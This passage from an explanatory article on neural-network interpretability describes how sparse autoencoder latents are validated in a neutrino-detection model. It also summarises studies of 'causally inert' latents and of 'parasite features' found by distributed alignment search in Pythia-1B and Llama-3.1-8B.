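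Clean events were almost as concentrated among latent 946's strongest activations as among latent 640's, so someone looking only at exemplars would probably have labelled both latents "clean". But latent 946's AUC was only 0.601, the score a latent would get by firing on about 20% of the clean events and none of the others. After matching, its AUC fell to 0.510, close to chance. The check rules out "clean" as its label, but the latent may still detect something more specific, such as an unusual kind of bright event with no match among the noisy ones.

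The verdicts also involve some judgement. Latent 261 looks a lot like latent 1006 in the table, since matching hardly reduced its AUC, but the researchers rejected latent 261 because it fired on only 2.4% of events.

Matching also left open whether latent 195 responds to many auxiliary pulses or to a lack of ordinary ones. Events with many auxiliary pulses almost always have few ordinary ones, so the researchers found no usable pairs of events that differed in auxiliary pulses but not in ordinary ones. Editing the inputs gave some evidence that the latent responds to auxiliary pulses. When the researchers added artificial auxiliary pulses to events, latent 195's activation rose and latent 640's fell.

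They also refined the label for latent 640. Among clean events, it separated bright from dim ones with an AUC of 0.821, so they call it a detector of bright, clean events.

Training another autoencoder on the same data gives different latents. Each of four autoencoders had a counterpart to latent 640, and three of these counterparts passed every matching test. The result for latent 195 was less stable, since only the original passed and one autoencoder had no counterpart.

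The researchers also searched for patterns they had not specified in advance. Of 91 latents active enough to test, 61 varied with the horizontal direction of the light, and 207 latents rose or fell steadily with the neutrino's vertical angle. These were the candidates most likely to reveal something unexpected, but none passed the selectivity check. Most of the 1,024 latents matched no concept the researchers tried.

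A missing latent doesn't mean the model lacks the concept. No latent in the final layer passed as a detector of an event's depth in the ice, but one in the second layer did, with an AUC of 0.986 that barely changed after matching.

### Removing a latent and writing a new value

For the third check, Bonnet-Guerrini and colleagues changed latents inside the model, as Huang and colleagues did with language-model neurons. The autoencoder rewrites the 256 numbers, h, as a sum over latents:

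h ≈ b + z₁f₁ + z₂f₂ + …

Here zⱼ is the activation of latent j, fⱼ is its direction, and b is a constant. Removing latent j sets zⱼ to 0, which subtracts zⱼfⱼ from the sum. Replacing zⱼ with a value w adds (w − zⱼ)fⱼ. The researchers took w from another event. For example, they gave a noisy event the activation that latent 640 has on a clean one. Steering also replaces zⱼ, but with a value the researcher chooses.

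Any change to h might affect the output a little, so each test used 20 matched controls, which were latents or sets of latents that fire about as often as the ones under test. An effect counted only if it exceeded a minimum size and was at least two standard deviations from the controls' average effect.

None of the three latents that passed the first two checks affected the direction head. Removing latent 640 increased the error in the predicted direction by 0.034°, compared with 0.024° for the controls. Writing values in also had no effect. By contrast, replacing all 256 numbers with their averages changed the predicted direction by 56°.

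The researchers then trained a second head on the same 256 numbers to predict the size of the direction error. As expected, an event's quality affected this prediction. The table gives the effect on 1 plus the predicted error in degrees.

| Latents removed | Change in actual direction error | Predicted error multiplied by |
|---|---|---|
| 640 | +0.03° | 1.36 |
| 640 and 1006 | +0.03° | 1.38 |
| 194 latents that fall as auxiliary pulses increase | −0.02° | 2.18 |
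| 195 | 0.00° | 0.94 |
| 135 latents that rise as auxiliary pulses increase | −0.01° | 0.92 |

Without latent 640, the second head predicted larger errors, as we would expect if the event no longer looked bright and clean. This held in all four autoencoders. The effect of latent 195 had the expected sign in all three autoencoders that contained a version of it, but it was large enough to count in only one of them. The published tests of the second head include latent 1006 only as part of a group, so its own contribution is unclear.

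The same latent can therefore be irrelevant to one task and important for another. If the researchers had tested only the direction head, they might have concluded that the model does not represent event quality, even though that information was available to other heads.

A large effect can also be misleading. Latent 973 tends to be more active in brighter events, but its activation is a very poor guide to the brightness of a single event, and it failed the selectivity check. Yet removing it increased the direction error by about 15° for bright clean events and 11° for dim ones. Raising it above its natural value also made the predictions worse. If the direction head used the latent as a measure of brightness, raising and lowering it should have different effects. Bonnet-Guerrini and colleagues conclude that the latent helps keep the whole representation in its usual form, and that any change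 to the latent does damage.

To find what the direction head uses, the researchers measured how its output responds to tiny changes in the 256 numbers. One direction in the space of these numbers accounted for 98% of the total sensitivity, and moving along it changed the predictions. It matched none of the named latents or physical quantities they tried, so it may be the study's best candidate for an unknown feature. However, a minority of very sensitive events dominates the total, and this direction accounted for none of the sensitivity in the typical event.

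### Latents that point the right way but never fire

Researchers sometimes identify a latent by its direction alone. They estimate a concept's direction in the layer, find the latent with the closest direction, and give it the concept's label. Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, tested this shortcut on a small artificial network where the correct directions were known. The network had to store 32 features in eight numbers, and it kept 22 of the features. Bal trained autoencoders with 128 latents and matched each feature to the latent with the closest direction. A match counted as successful if the absolute cosine similarity was at least 0.90, where 1 means that the two directions lie on the same line.

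Bal calls a matched latent causally inert if it never fires when the feature is present. Removing such a latent does nothing because its activation is already zero. In a good autoencoder, all 22 features were successfully matched, but two of the matched latents were inert even though their similarity was above 0.999.

The reason is that networks can save space by giving two features opposite directions. Suppose that feature A adds +w to the layer and feature B adds −w. An autoencoder needs only one latent for this line, and its activation is roughly

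z = max(0, h · w)

Feature A makes the latent fire, but feature B makes h · w negative, so the activation is 0. A comparison that ignores the sign still gives both features a perfect match. This happened with both inert matches in the good autoencoder. In each case, the same latent fired every time for the opposite feature.

These latents could still steer the network. Forcing one to a negative value produced feature B strongly and left other features almost unchanged. "Causally inert" is therefore too strong a name, since the latent can produce feature B even though it can't detect it. But these latents never have negative activations in normal use, so the steering result doesn't show how the network itself produces feature B.

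The abstract gives a much higher figure for a deliberately poor autoencoder, with up to 77% of successfully matched features inert. In that experiment, 17 of 22 matched latents never fired, but only one of the 17 had a similarity of at least 0.90, so most of them were not successful matches. When Bal repeated the training with stricter control over random differences between runs, three of the 18 successful matches were inert.

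The evidence from a real model is thin. Bal wrote prompts for 83 concepts and tested a published autoencoder for GPT-2 small. Even with the threshold lowered to 0.5, only seven concepts had a successful match, and one of the seven latents was inert. One latent was the closest match for eight concepts, including astronomy, cryptography and law. Checking whether a latent fires on examples of its concept takes very little computation and would have exposed every inert match in the study.

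### Parasite features

A direction can respond to a concept and change the output when researchers intervene on it, even if the network itself doesn't use it that way. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) shows how this can happen when an algorithm searches for the direction. The paper studies distributed alignment search, which starts with a hypothesis about a step in the network's computation. The method then looks for a direction along which swapping the activation between two inputs changes the output as the hypothesis predicts.

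They define two kinds of direction:

- A discriminative direction u separates inputs by a concept. For some threshold δ > 0, h · u is above δ for every input with the concept and below −δ for every input without it.
- A steering direction v controls an output. For some threshold δ′ > 0, the network gives one answer whenever h · v is above δ′ and the opposite answer whenever it is below −δ′.

A parasite feature combines two directions, u and v, that are causally independent in the network, meaning that the network doesn't normally use u to set v. The search finds a mixture of u and v, so a difference in the concept moves the network's activations along v.

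Suppose a language model represents a sentence with two numbers. The first is −1 if the subject is a man and 1 if it is a woman. The second controls the verb, which is plural if the number is above 0 and singular otherwise. "The man next to the counter" is (−1, −0.5) and "The woman next to the counter" is (1, −0.5), so both correctly get "is". Swapping either number between the sentences leaves the verb singular, because the first doesn't affect the verb and the second is −0.5 in both.

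We can also swap the activation along the diagonal halfway between the two axes. The woman's sentence is further along this diagonal, so copying its position to the man's sentence adds 1 to both of that sentence's coordinates. This moves the man's sentence to (0, 0.5) and changes the verb to "are". The model doesn't use the subject's gender to choose between a singular and a plural verb, but this swap makes it look as if it does.

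Sutter and colleagues found the same effect in real language models. In Pythia-1B, they searched for a feature that gives men singular verbs and women plural ones. English has no such rule, and the model had no reason to learn one. They still found a direction that strongly affected the verb's number in sentences not used in the search.

The other experiment is more worrying because the hypothesis was plausible. Llama-3.1-8B adds two-digit numbers with over 99% accuracy, and might do so by carrying a one, as people do. If a feature represents the carry, copying its value from 18 + 11, which has no carry, to 27 + 64, which has one, should change the answer from 91 to 81. The search found a feature that passed this test.

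Three further results suggest that it was a parasite:

- When the researchers moved inputs around in the two dimensions that the search had found, one direction separated sums with a carry from those without, and a direction at right angles to it changed the answer. For a genuine feature, the one that matches verbs to singular and plural subjects, the two directions could coincide.
- Removing both dimensions reduced accuracy only from 99.1% to 98.8%. Removing two random dimensions left it at 99.12% on average, with a spread of 0.13 percentage points.
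- The same method could use the carry to add or subtract amounts other than 10, which carrying a one would never do.

The second result is the least certain. The drop is small, but larger than the typical effect of removing random dimensions, and networks can sometimes make up for a missing part. The definition also depends on what "causally independent" means, which Sutter and colleagues leave informal. Independence is easy to accept for a person's gender and a verb's number, but harder to establish for a carry and a change of 10, which are related in arithmetic.

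They also prove that a suitable mixture exists whenever a network has both kinds of direction and the concept separates the inputs widely enough relative to the spread within each group. The proof covers any invertible linear map, a broader class than the rotations researchers normally use. A second version covers rotations under stricter conditions. In both experiments, rotations alone worked less well than a slightly more flexible map.

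Sutter and colleagues did not test sparse autoencoders, but they speculate that an autoencoder could merge a discriminative and a steering direction into a single latent. The risk may be lower than with their own method, because a standard autoencoder is trained to reconstruct activations, not to change the output.

Researchers could check a latent by comparing the effect of steering with the effect of a real change in the input. In the two-number example, changing "man" to "woman" moves the sentence from (−1, −0.5) to (1, −0.5) and leaves the verb unchanged, but the swap along the diagonal makes the verb plural. For a protein latent that seems to detect an unknown motif, researchers could alter the motif in the sequence and see whether the model's predictions change as they do when the latent is removed.
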